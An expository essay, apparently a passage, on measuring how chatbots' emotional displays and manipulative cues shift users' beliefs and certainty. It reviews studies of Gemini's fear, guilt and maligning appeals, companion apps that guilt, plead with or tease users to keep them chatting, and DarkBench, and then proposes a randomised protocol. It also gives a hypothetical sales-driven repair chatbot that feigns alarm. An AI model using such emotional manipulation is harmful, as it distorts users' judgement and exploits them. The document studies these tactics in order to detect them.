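The results for individual cues are the closest to the appraisal-tendency framework. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards Gemini's position, or to act on it, when Gemini had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in Gemini's favour when it had maligned others or cast doubt on sources such as the media.

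The framework doesn't explain this general tendency to move towards or away from Gemini. Maligning others could make users angry, and so surer of whatever they already believed. In that case, those who agreed with Gemini should have become firmer, and those who disagreed should have been less likely to change sides. Fear should have had the opposite effects, making supporters waver and opponents easier to move.

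The correlations can't be evidence against the framework either, because the researchers did not assign the cues at random. Gemini's use of the cues may have depended partly on how the conversation was going. Suppose Gemini tends to appeal to fear when a user resists, and an appeal to fear always raises the chance of changing the user's mind by 5 percentage points. The table shows what could happen in 200 conversations.

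| Users | Changed sides after an appeal to fear | Changed sides without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily persuaded | 13 of 20 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Stubborn | 15 of 60 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 80 (35%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

Fear increases change in both kinds of user, but overall it is associated with less change because Gemini mostly uses it on stubborn people. Maligning could look effective for a similar reason, for instance if it comes up most often on topics where people don't hold strong views. Longer conversations also give every cue more chances to appear, and people who keep talking may differ from those who stop early.

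Chance is another possible explanation. Akbulut and colleagues compared each common cue with four outcomes, for a total of 16 to 32 correlations, and did not correct for the number of tests. Even if no cue were related to any outcome, one or two of these correlations would probably reach the usual threshold for significance. The researchers present the analysis as exploratory and revised it after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

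The result for guilt also conflicts with earlier research. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work suggesting that guilt makes people more likely to agree, while anger sometimes leads them to argue back. But this research concerns emotions people feel. An appeal to guilt may make one user feel guilty and another insulted, but the appeal gets the same label either way.

### What the scale does not record

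Akbulut and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt angry, afraid, guilty or sad. The final survey asked whether Gemini had been knowledgeable, balanced, repetitive, enjoyable and so on. Any explanation of the results in terms of users' emotions, including one based on the framework, is therefore a guess.

They also didn't ask how confident people were, only where they placed themselves between 0 and 100. In policy, someone at 80 might be a confident moderate or an enthusiast with serious doubts. In finance, the number is the share of money in one fund, so an investor who is certain that an even split is best would be at 50, the same as someone with no idea. When the researchers report stronger beliefs in the finance results, they mean that people divided their money less evenly.

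The two belief outcomes leave out a lot even as measures of how far people moved. People who start opposed to Gemini's goal count as changed only if they cross the midpoint. People who start neutral or in agreement count as having a stronger belief only if they move at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table shows three hypothetical people who support a policy that Gemini is arguing against.

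| First answer | Second answer | What happened | Recorded as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 55 | Support weakened a lot | No change of side |
| 80 | 95 | Support grew stronger | No change of side |
| 52 | 48 | Hardly moved | Change of side |

So if a user became angry in response to a chatbot's anger and held an opposing view more firmly, as the framework predicts, Akbulut and colleagues' measure would count them the same way as a user whose support had nearly disappeared. It would also miss any doubt that didn't make a user change sides, such as the doubt Zhang and colleagues hoped to create with their angry balloons. The original answers would show these changes, and the researchers plan to release their data.

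The behavioural measures come closer to measuring certainty in some ways. The petition always matched the participant's final view, so signing it could have shown commitment to either side. But the researchers count a signature only when the petition matches the chatbot's goal, which makes the outcome partly another measure of persuasion.

In finance, people might stake their bonus because they were sure of their strategy or because they liked to gamble. The stake could double, stay the same or halve, so on average it paid off for anyone who thought a gain was more than half as likely as a loss. A person could reasonably take that bet without much confidence. If an angry chatbot led more people to stake their bonus, we couldn't tell from this measure whether it had changed their decision certainty or their risk preference.

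People's actions and the strength of their beliefs can also diverge. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to commit to an action, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues chose after consulting experts also leave out emotion displayed by the chatbot itself. El-Sayed and colleagues include this in their wider account of how AI persuades, calling it affective simulation and noting that it can induce emotions in users. But they classify it as a way of seeming human rather than as a manipulative strategy. If Gemini wrote "This makes me so angry" without accusing or frightening anyone, the reply would probably not be counted as manipulative. The experiments used only text, so they do not cover animated balloons or voices either.

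### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured what users felt. It examined how chatbots in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when a user tries to leave.

The first test covered six popular apps. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps gave manipulative replies in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so the rate across all six was 31%. Most often, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, it pleaded neglect, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

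In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
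| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did, but this is not clearly an effect of emotion, because the goodbye closes the conversation while the other replies invite a response. The most effective reply showed hardly any emotion and left something unsaid. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of its effect.

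Participants also rated how angry, guilty and curious they had felt when they received the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Anger partly explained why participants sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt explained none of the effects, even though begging someone to stay seems designed to cause it. So the emotion a message appeals to can differ from the one that makes people respond.

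Users seem to have been angry at the chatbot for trying to control them, which doesn't look like emotional contagion. A chatbot that begs a user to stay displays need, but some users responded with irritation, for example by joking that it would stop existing once they left. The evidence is limited because participants rated their feelings from memory after the conversation, and a long argument with the chatbot could have coloured those memories. It is still more informative about users' anger than the balloon experiment or Akbulut and colleagues' work.

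The experiment doesn't measure certainty. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after the manipulative replies, and in about 75% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. A user who writes "You can't stop me" has stayed longer and counts as more engaged, but may be more certain than before about wanting to go. If anger makes people more certain, one might expect angry users to repeat that they are leaving. But people also do this just to be polite, and 43% of these users replied politely.

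Complaints wouldn't reveal the most effective tactic either. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated the app. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, they found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more likely to want to quit the app or criticise it to others. Begging and grabbing the user's arm drew much stronger reactions but kept people for less time, so a company that watched only for complaints would remove those tactics and keep the one that worked best.

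### Benchmarks and developers' reports

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts that they can give to any model. *DarkBench* (2025) consists of 660 prompts meant to bring out six kinds of manipulative behavior, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. Its developers wrote some by hand and had language models generate the rest. They tested 14 models and used another model to judge the replies.

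A benchmark like this measures only a model's propensity for the behaviour when prompts try to provoke it. It is useful for comparing models or noticing that a new version has become worse. It can't show whether a reply would make anyone feel an emotion, change their mind or become more certain, because it has no human participants. Akbulut and colleagues' policy results suggest that such effects would be hard to infer from a count of cues.

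Developers have started to address manipulation in their public documents. Google used Akbulut and colleagues' method for the harmful manipulation results in a November 2025 safety report and in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its test results. The 2026 paper adds the propensity results and detailed comparisons between subjects and countries. Akbulut and colleagues also point to Anthropic's 2024 study of how persuasive its models are and to OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025. A study of persuasiveness may count good arguments along with manipulation, while the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and doesn't measure what they do.

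### What EU rules require

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

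The ban does not require an intention to manipulate, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum. So it could cover emotional displays that nobody planned. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities gained the power to enforce the ban that August, but about a year after it began, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that none had announced any action.

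Process harm alone therefore doesn't break this rule. Neither does a shift of a few points in confidence that changes no decision, even if an erupting balloon caused it. Misplaced certainty could still fall under the ban if, for example, it led someone to refuse medical treatment they would otherwise have accepted. Experiments can't easily test for this because researchers may not cause participants significant harm. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues measured small donations and bets, and they argue that minor effects on individuals could add up to serious harm across a society.

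The EU also has a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this chapter requires developers of the most advanced models always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

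The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page calls for a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and lighter checks, which may be automated, throughout its life. A benchmark could be one of the lighter checks. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so most makers of companion apps probably don't have to follow them.

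The chapter also applies to models rather than the products built on them, although developers should consider the software that others can reasonably be expected to build around a model. An animated speech balloon is part of the product. A developer could therefore test a model's text thoroughly, find almost no manipulative cues, and still not know how users respond when an app displays the same words in a balloon that spits fire.

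## A test that could tell the explanations apart

To learn how an angry balloon affects users, a developer has to compare people who see one with people who see something else. Zhang and colleagues compared angry balloons with plain ones and had the assistant oppose every participant, so guilt, fear, inference or livelier movement could each explain their result.

The protocol below is a proposal that nobody has run. It follows published practice in its separate ratings of stance and certainty, its questions with known answers, and its statistical tests. The new parts are a neutral balloon as lively as the angry one, a notice telling chatbot users that the animation is random, the order of the stages, and the rule for when a shift in certainty counts as manipulation.

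### What users see

Researchers write two messages for every question, one for each possible answer, and all users read the same wording. Only the balloon and a one-line caption differ. The caption gives the cause of the animated reaction. In the ransom dilemma, the cause could be the user's own answer, the guerrillas' violence, or an earlier conversation about a cancelled concert.

| Balloon | What the caption explains | Groups |
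| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry, frightened or sad | The agent is reacting to the user, a third party or an unrelated event | 9 |
| Angry, frightened or sad | A computer picked the animation at random | 3 |
| Lively but neutral | Nothing about emotion, or that a computer picked the animation at random | 2 |
| Plain | No animation to explain | 1 |

For each question, a computer decides at random whether the agent argues for or against the user's answer. This lets researchers compare agreement with opposition without recruiting separate groups. It also keeps the agent from disagreeing every time, which might soon lead users to ignore its anger.

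The same anger can push people's opinions in different directions depending on its target. Van Kleef, van den Berg and Heerdink (2015), in *The Persuasive Power of Emotions*, showed 55 people a news interview about Greenpeace. When the speaker was angry about Greenpeace, viewers' opinion of it fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale. In their experiment with classmates, anger about the participant's own opinion tended to win over people who were inclined to think things through.

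Anger about a cancelled concert gives users no information about ransoms, but users could still catch the anger. *Comparing Integral and Incidental Emotions* (Hillebrandt and Barclay, 2017) applies this distinction to the emotions that negotiators express. If anger about the concert changes users' certainty about the ransom more than lively but neutral remarks about the balloon do, inference is an unlikely explanation.

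### Telling users that the animation is random

In the earlier Bayesian example, an angry balloon lowered a user's confidence in paying from 80% to 64%. A user who knew that a computer had picked the balloon at random should stay at 80%. The balloon would look just as angry, so telling users this should weaken its effect on their feelings less than its effect on their inferences.

In the closest precedent, *Interpersonal effects of emotion in a multi-round Trust Game*, Tortosa, Strizhko and colleagues (2013) had students decide 252 times whether to keep a coin or share it with a partner, who might then split a larger sum with them. The partner's photograph showed a happy, angry or neutral face at random, and the expression did not predict whether the partner would reciprocate. Students shared in 70% of rounds with a happy face and 49% with an angry one. In the last block of rounds, the figures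 were still 67% and 44%, so they had not learned to ignore the faces.

Other students played the same game after learning that the computer assigned the expressions at random. They shared in 60% of rounds with a happy face and 59% with an angry one. If the first group had responded differently to the two faces simply because they caught the emotions in the photographs, the second group should have done so too.

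This is encouraging but weak evidence. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so students were not randomly assigned to receive the notice. The second experiment had 32 participants, but its reported statistics imply that the analysis included only 18. It also measured cooperation rather than certainty, which a notice might affect differently.

The notice should therefore be part of a single randomised experiment, with the lively neutral balloon as the comparison. The table gives invented figures for how much users' certainty changes after the agent opposes them.

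| Caption | Angry balloon | Lively neutral balloon | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent is reacting to the guerrillas | −8 points | −2 points | −6 points |
| A computer picked the animation | −3 points | −2 points | −1 point |

Here the chatbot's anger lowers users' certainty by 6 points when they think the anger means something and by 1 point when they know it doesn't, so 5 of the 6 points depend on that belief.

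Inference may not account for all 5 points, because the notice may also help users dismiss their own irritation as a reaction to a meaningless cartoon. It could also stop them from catching the anger, if people catch anger only when they think somebody is angry. The groups with the concert caption can help here, because their agent seems angry about something irrelevant. If concert anger affects certainty and random anger doesn't, that suggests that users catch the anger, but only from an agent they believe is angry. An effect that remains despite the notice is easier to interpret, because inference can hardly explain it.

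### What to measure, and when

Each user answers ten factual questions and two moral dilemmas, choosing one of two answers to each and then rating how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for complete certainty. After reading the agent's message, they choose and rate again, so changes in stance can be measured separately from changes in certainty.

Researchers should ask participants about their feelings straight after the display, before the second answer. De Freitas and colleagues used three ratings for anger ("I felt angry", "I felt aggravated" and "I felt mad"), although their participants rated their anger from memory. Researchers would add similar ratings for fear, sadness and guilt, and ask what each feeling is about. Genç and colleagues similarly measured participants' feelings towards themselves separately from their feelings towards the charity's cause. For the ransom, researchers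 should distinguish anger at the guerrillas from anger at the chatbot.

Asking people how they feel can change what they do next, because a user who has just reported being irritated by a balloon may try to discount the irritation. So only a random half of the users should rate their feelings before answering again. If the balloon affects both halves equally, the questions probably didn't change the result. If it affects only the half that wasn't asked, the feelings may have influenced users' answers until users noticed them.

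Researchers could check these reports against bodily measures in a smaller laboratory study. Choi and colleagues recorded heart rate as well as sweating, because earlier studies had found that people's hearts slow more at unpleasant sights than at pleasant ones. Together the two measures give some idea of how strong and how unpleasant a reaction is, but they can't distinguish anger from fear.

The test for carryover comes after the last question, when users estimate the chances of events unrelated to the conversation, such as winning an award, having a stroke or being sued. The list should balance good and bad events, and harms with and without someone to blame, since anger may affect the estimates for each kind differently.

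The events must also be unrelated enough to the conversation that users can't reason from one to the other. In the Greenpeace experiment, viewers of the angry interview also rated Greenpeace's actions as less justified than viewers of a happy one did (50 versus 59 on a 100-point scale). Their concern about global warming was 4 points lower, but this difference was not significant. People could have adjusted these opinions to keep them consistent, without any carryover of emotion.

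Users then say whether they think the agent believes paying is wrong, how sure they think it is, and whom they think it blames. Asking earlier might prompt inferences users would not otherwise have made.

Another test can separate the two routes without asking people about their feelings. Van Kleef and colleagues told 43 students about a plan to drop bobsleighing from the Olympics and showed them someone's happy or sad reaction to it. Sadness should have made the students like bobsleighing less if they caught the emotion, but more if they treated it as information, because people are sad to lose good things. The students who read the sad reaction liked bobsleighing more. In a similar test, a chatbot could express sadness about a plan to close a swimming pool, and users could then rate the pool.

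### Comparing certainty with accuracy

Researchers can use factual questions to compare people's certainty with how often they are correct. They can't do this with a question about a ransom, because nobody can say whether a user who becomes surer is right to do so.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a precedent in which persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong quiz answers. People who took the quiz alone got about 70% right. When human persuaders argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62.4%. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the humans, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones.

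Suppose that users in one group answer questions before and after an agent with an angry balloon agrees with them.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 70% | 85% |
| Correct answers | 65% | 65% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 5 points | 20 points |

Users were overconfident by 5 points at the start. Afterwards they were 15 points more confident but no more accurate, so their overconfidence grew to 20 points. If their accuracy had risen to 80%, the extra confidence would have been justified and their overconfidence would have stayed at 5 points.

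The angry balloon may not cause the whole increase, because an agent that agrees with people will probably make them surer with any balloon. If overconfidence also rises with the lively neutral balloon, to 16 points, the anger has added only 4 points.

An average can also hide which answers users became surer of. If users' confidence rose from 70% to 93% on right answers and stayed at 70% on wrong ones, the overall average would still be about 85%. The overconfidence score would be the same, but users would have become better at telling what they know from what they don't. Researchers should report confidence in right and wrong answers separately.

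The questions should range from easy to hard. In an exploratory analysis, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that people who were unsure were about equally easy to sway towards a right or a wrong answer. Confidence protected people from being swayed much more when they were right than when they were wrong. If all the questions were very hard, nearly everyone would be guessing, and the experiment would not show whether an angry balloon weakens this protection for people who are confident and right.

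Asking each person ten questions instead of one would also measure accuracy more precisely. With 428 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy (for a 90% confidence interval) would be about 5 percentage points with one question and about 2 with ten.

### Analysing the results

The researchers should register their predictions before collecting data, including which way they expect certainty to move when the agent agrees and when it opposes. They should also name one main comparison, the angry balloon against the lively neutral one. Otherwise they could choose among dozens of comparisons after seeing the results.

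Researchers can adjust for each user's first answer and first certainty rating, because the balloon can't have affected those. They should not adjust for feelings measured after the display or exclude users who misread the balloon, for the reasons Montgomery and colleagues give.

A mediation analysis could estimate how much of the balloon's effect passes through users' anger. But the computer randomly assigns only the balloons, not users' anger. Users who care a lot about hostage-taking may become angrier and also hold firmer views, so anger would seem to cause certainty even if it didn't.

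de Melo and colleagues supplemented their mediation analyses with a causal-chain design, which tests each link in a separate experiment. To apply this to the felt route, one experiment would test whether the balloon makes users angry. Another would make users angry with a film and test whether they become more certain. For the inference route, the second experiment would replace the film with a plain sentence, such as "The assistant thinks that paying would be a grave wrong."

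This is better evidence, but multiplying the two links can still mislead. Suppose half the users catch 0.6 standard deviations of anger, but anger doesn't affect their certainty. The other half catch none, although each standard deviation of anger would raise their certainty by 0.4. The average links are 0.3 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.06, but the balloon's true effect through anger is zero because the users who catch the anger are not the ones it would influence.

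### What a null result can show

If the angry balloon makes no significant difference, it may have no effect or the experiment may have been too small. An equivalence test can help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

If certainty ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, a threshold of 0.2 standard deviations is 3 points. Suppose the angry group ends up 1 point less certain than the neutral group. With 49 people in each group, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 4 points, so the experiment would be inconclusive. With 428 in each, it would run from about −2.7 to 0.7. The researchers could then conclude that any effect is smaller than 3 points in either direction.

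An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In an example from the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, two groups differ in mood by 0.32 points, and the researchers care only about differences of at least 0.5. With 200 people in each group, the data rule out both a difference of zero and a difference of 0.5.

The 3-point threshold is partly arbitrary. Researchers could give it a firmer basis by letting users look up each answer before submitting it. If a 3-point shift hardly changes how many users look up answers, a larger threshold would be reasonable.

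### How many people

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. This gives about 175 for a difference of 0.3 and 393 for a difference of 0.2. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

Testing whether the random notice removes the balloon's effect takes more people. The test compares the difference between angry and neutral without the notice to the same difference with it (an interaction), so random error in both differences affects the result. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, each group must be at least twice as large as in the original two-group experiment, even if the notice removes the effect completely. If it removes only 70% of the effect, each group must be four times as large.

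| Aim | People per group | Groups | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect an effect of 0.3 | 175 | 2 | 350 |
| Detect an effect of 0.2 | 393 | 2 | 786 |
| Rule out effects of 0.2 or more, if the true effect is zero | 428 | 2 | 856 |
| Detect that the notice removes all of a 0.2 effect | 785 | 4 | 3,140 |
| Detect that the notice removes 70% of it | 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 |
| Detect that the notice removes half of it | 3,140 | 4 | 12,560 |

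The last total is 16 times the number needed to detect the effect itself. A 2023 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the same multiple. In a balanced experiment, an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main-effect estimate. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, the sample must be 4² = 16 times as big.

Comparing agreement with opposition takes fewer participants. If inference makes anger lower certainty by 0.2 when the agent opposes the user and raise it by 0.2 when the agent agrees, the two effects differ by 0.4. Even with different people in the agreement and opposition conditions, about 197 per group would be enough.

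Adjusting for the first certainty rating reduces all these sample sizes. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the random variation (0.7² = 0.49), so a test that needed 393 people per group would need about 200.

### Running it in stages

With 785 people in each of the 15 groups, the full design would need 11,775 people, slightly more than Akbulut and colleagues recruited for their nine experiments. Few university teams could afford that. A team that ran the design in stages could use the results of each experiment to decide whether the next is worth running.

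| Stage | Groups | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Pilot the balloons | Viewers rate the emotion and liveliness of each design | About 100 |
| 2. Look for an effect | Angry, lively neutral, plain | 1,284 |
| 3. Test inference | Angry or lively neutral, with or without the random notice | 3,140 |
| 4. Vary the target | Anger at the user, a third party or an unrelated event; lively neutral | 1,572 |
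| 5. Test other emotions | Frightened, sad, lively neutral | 1,284 |

The five stages together need about 7,400 people, or perhaps half that if the first ratings are good predictors. In stages 2 and 3, the anger is about a third party, as in the balloon experiment. A team with money for only one experiment should run stage 2, which tests whether anger has more effect than lively movement and whether the effect reverses when the agent agrees.

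After a null result for certainty in stage 2, the team should stop only if equivalence tests show that the angry balloon also makes no meaningful difference to users' feelings or to what they think the agent believes. Otherwise, feeling and inference could be having opposite effects on certainty that cancel out.

Because the team is working in stages, it will miss some combinations. For example, if a sad balloon makes users less certain only when the sadness is about them, none of these experiments would detect it.

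### Does the model do this by itself?

In the tests so far, researchers have chosen which emotion the model shows. A model that shows anger only on request is less worrying than one that starts showing it unprompted when it has something to sell. A test of propensity, which measures how often the model does this unprompted, can use its ordinary replies.

Testers can reuse the three sets of instructions from Akbulut and colleagues: manipulate the user, pursue a hidden goal, or just help the user decide. Reviewers would count replies in which the model expresses an emotion of its own, such as "This makes me furious", separately from appeals to the user's fear or guilt. If the app has animated balloons, the model should be able to choose one or none for each reply. Testers could then see whether it chooses the angry balloon more often when it has a goal.

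A language model can do most of the counting, but people need to check it. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human labels on 499 replies for such a check. Measuring rare displays also requires many conversations. If a model shows no anger in 1,000 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 conversations in every million.

The timing of a display matters as much as its frequency. Suppose a home-repair chatbot shows alarm in 40% of conversations about dangerous faults and 5% of conversations about harmless ones. A user who is 90% sure that a fault is harmless should become less sure when the chatbot looks alarmed. The chance that the fault is dangerous rises from 10% to

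(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.085 = 0.47

Now suppose the company gives the chatbot the goal of selling inspections, and it begins to show alarm in 30% of conversations about harmless faults. The same alarm should then raise the chance of danger only to

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.31 = 0.13

Users who don't know about the goal will still react as if the chance were 47%. Testers can detect the problem by giving the model cases of known seriousness and comparing its displays with and without the goal.

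### Simulated users

Testers could save money by having language models play the users. Simulated users are reasonable for finding software faults and for a first look at propensity, although they inflated the rate of manipulative cues in the tests by Akbulut and colleagues.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for people for studying how beliefs change. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with matched human participants. None of the models reproduced people's initial stances, and their changes of belief also differed significantly from people's when they weren't given the real stances. When given realistic stances, some models came close to people on average, but they tended to change their views more often and in smaller steps. They also failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing.

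*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) describes checking a simulation by giving models arguments that people have already read and comparing the models' judgements with those people's responses. Nobody seems to have done this for angry balloons. Even a simulation that passed would provide little evidence about the felt route, because a model could predict an angry person's answer without anything in it working like anger.

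### Ethics and debriefing

The experiment deceives most of its participants. A computer picks every emotional balloon at random, so the captions about what the agent is reacting to are false. The agent also argues for wrong answers. Participants should know from the consent form that some of what they read may be misleading, and an independent committee should review the plan. The topics should exclude decisions participants are currently facing, such as whether to take a medicine.

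Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video and written explanation, followed by a required quiz. This protocol would do the same and add a list of the correct answers and the false arguments. People may stay overconfident even after learning that the agent misled them, so researchers should ask for one more certainty rating after the debriefing. If certainty has not returned to its earlier level, they should improve the debriefing before the next stage.

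Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know the truth. This may distort the results if people who saw the angry balloon withdraw more often, so the researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group.

### When a shift counts as manipulation

Almost any message can change how certain people are. A workable rule would count a shift in certainty as manipulation if it meets two conditions. First, the emotional display must cause a shift at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, compared with an equally lively neutral display that uses the same words. Second, the shift must be larger than the information in the display justifies.

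The display in the balloon protocol contains no information, so any large enough shift counts, whichever route produced it. If the random notice removes the effect, users had relied on a false belief about what the animation meant. If the effect persists, the display changed their certainty even though they knew it meant nothing.

With a real product, testers would have to compare the shift in users' confidence with the emotional display's track record. When the repair chatbot has a sales goal, its alarm justifies lowering a user's confidence that the fault is harmless from 90% to 87%. If confidence falls to 53% instead, the other 34 points count as manipulation.

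A critic could object that this rule penalizes honest emphasis. Suppose a user mentions headaches that disappear whenever they leave the house, and a chatbot responds with alarm about carbon monoxide. The user becomes much surer that they should get out and call for help. The same words in a calm tone might not have persuaded them to leave. The alarm helped the user understand how serious the situation was, and it would be perverse to train a model to hide it.

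The rule allows for this if the chatbot reserves its alarm for serious cases, because the shift is then justified. Researchers can check this using questions with known answers. The alarm is informing users if those who see it become surer mainly when they are right, but not if they become equally sure of right and wrong answers. The same check works for a lively display that only makes people read a good argument more carefully.

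Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the rule is harder to apply to the ransom. Researchers could instead vary the quality of the agent's argument. If users with a neutral balloon respond much more to a strong argument than to a weak one, and users with an angry balloon respond about equally to both, the anger has probably weakened their reasoning. This effect would be another interaction, so the study would need a sample large enough to detect one.

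The rule leaves out intention because testers can measure what a display does more easily than why a model or designer chose it. The rule can also miss manipulation that happens to lead people to the truth. A chatbot that shames a user into giving up a false belief may leave them more accurate and better calibrated, and would then pass a test that measured only certainty and accuracy. Testers need the propensity count to catch the shaming.
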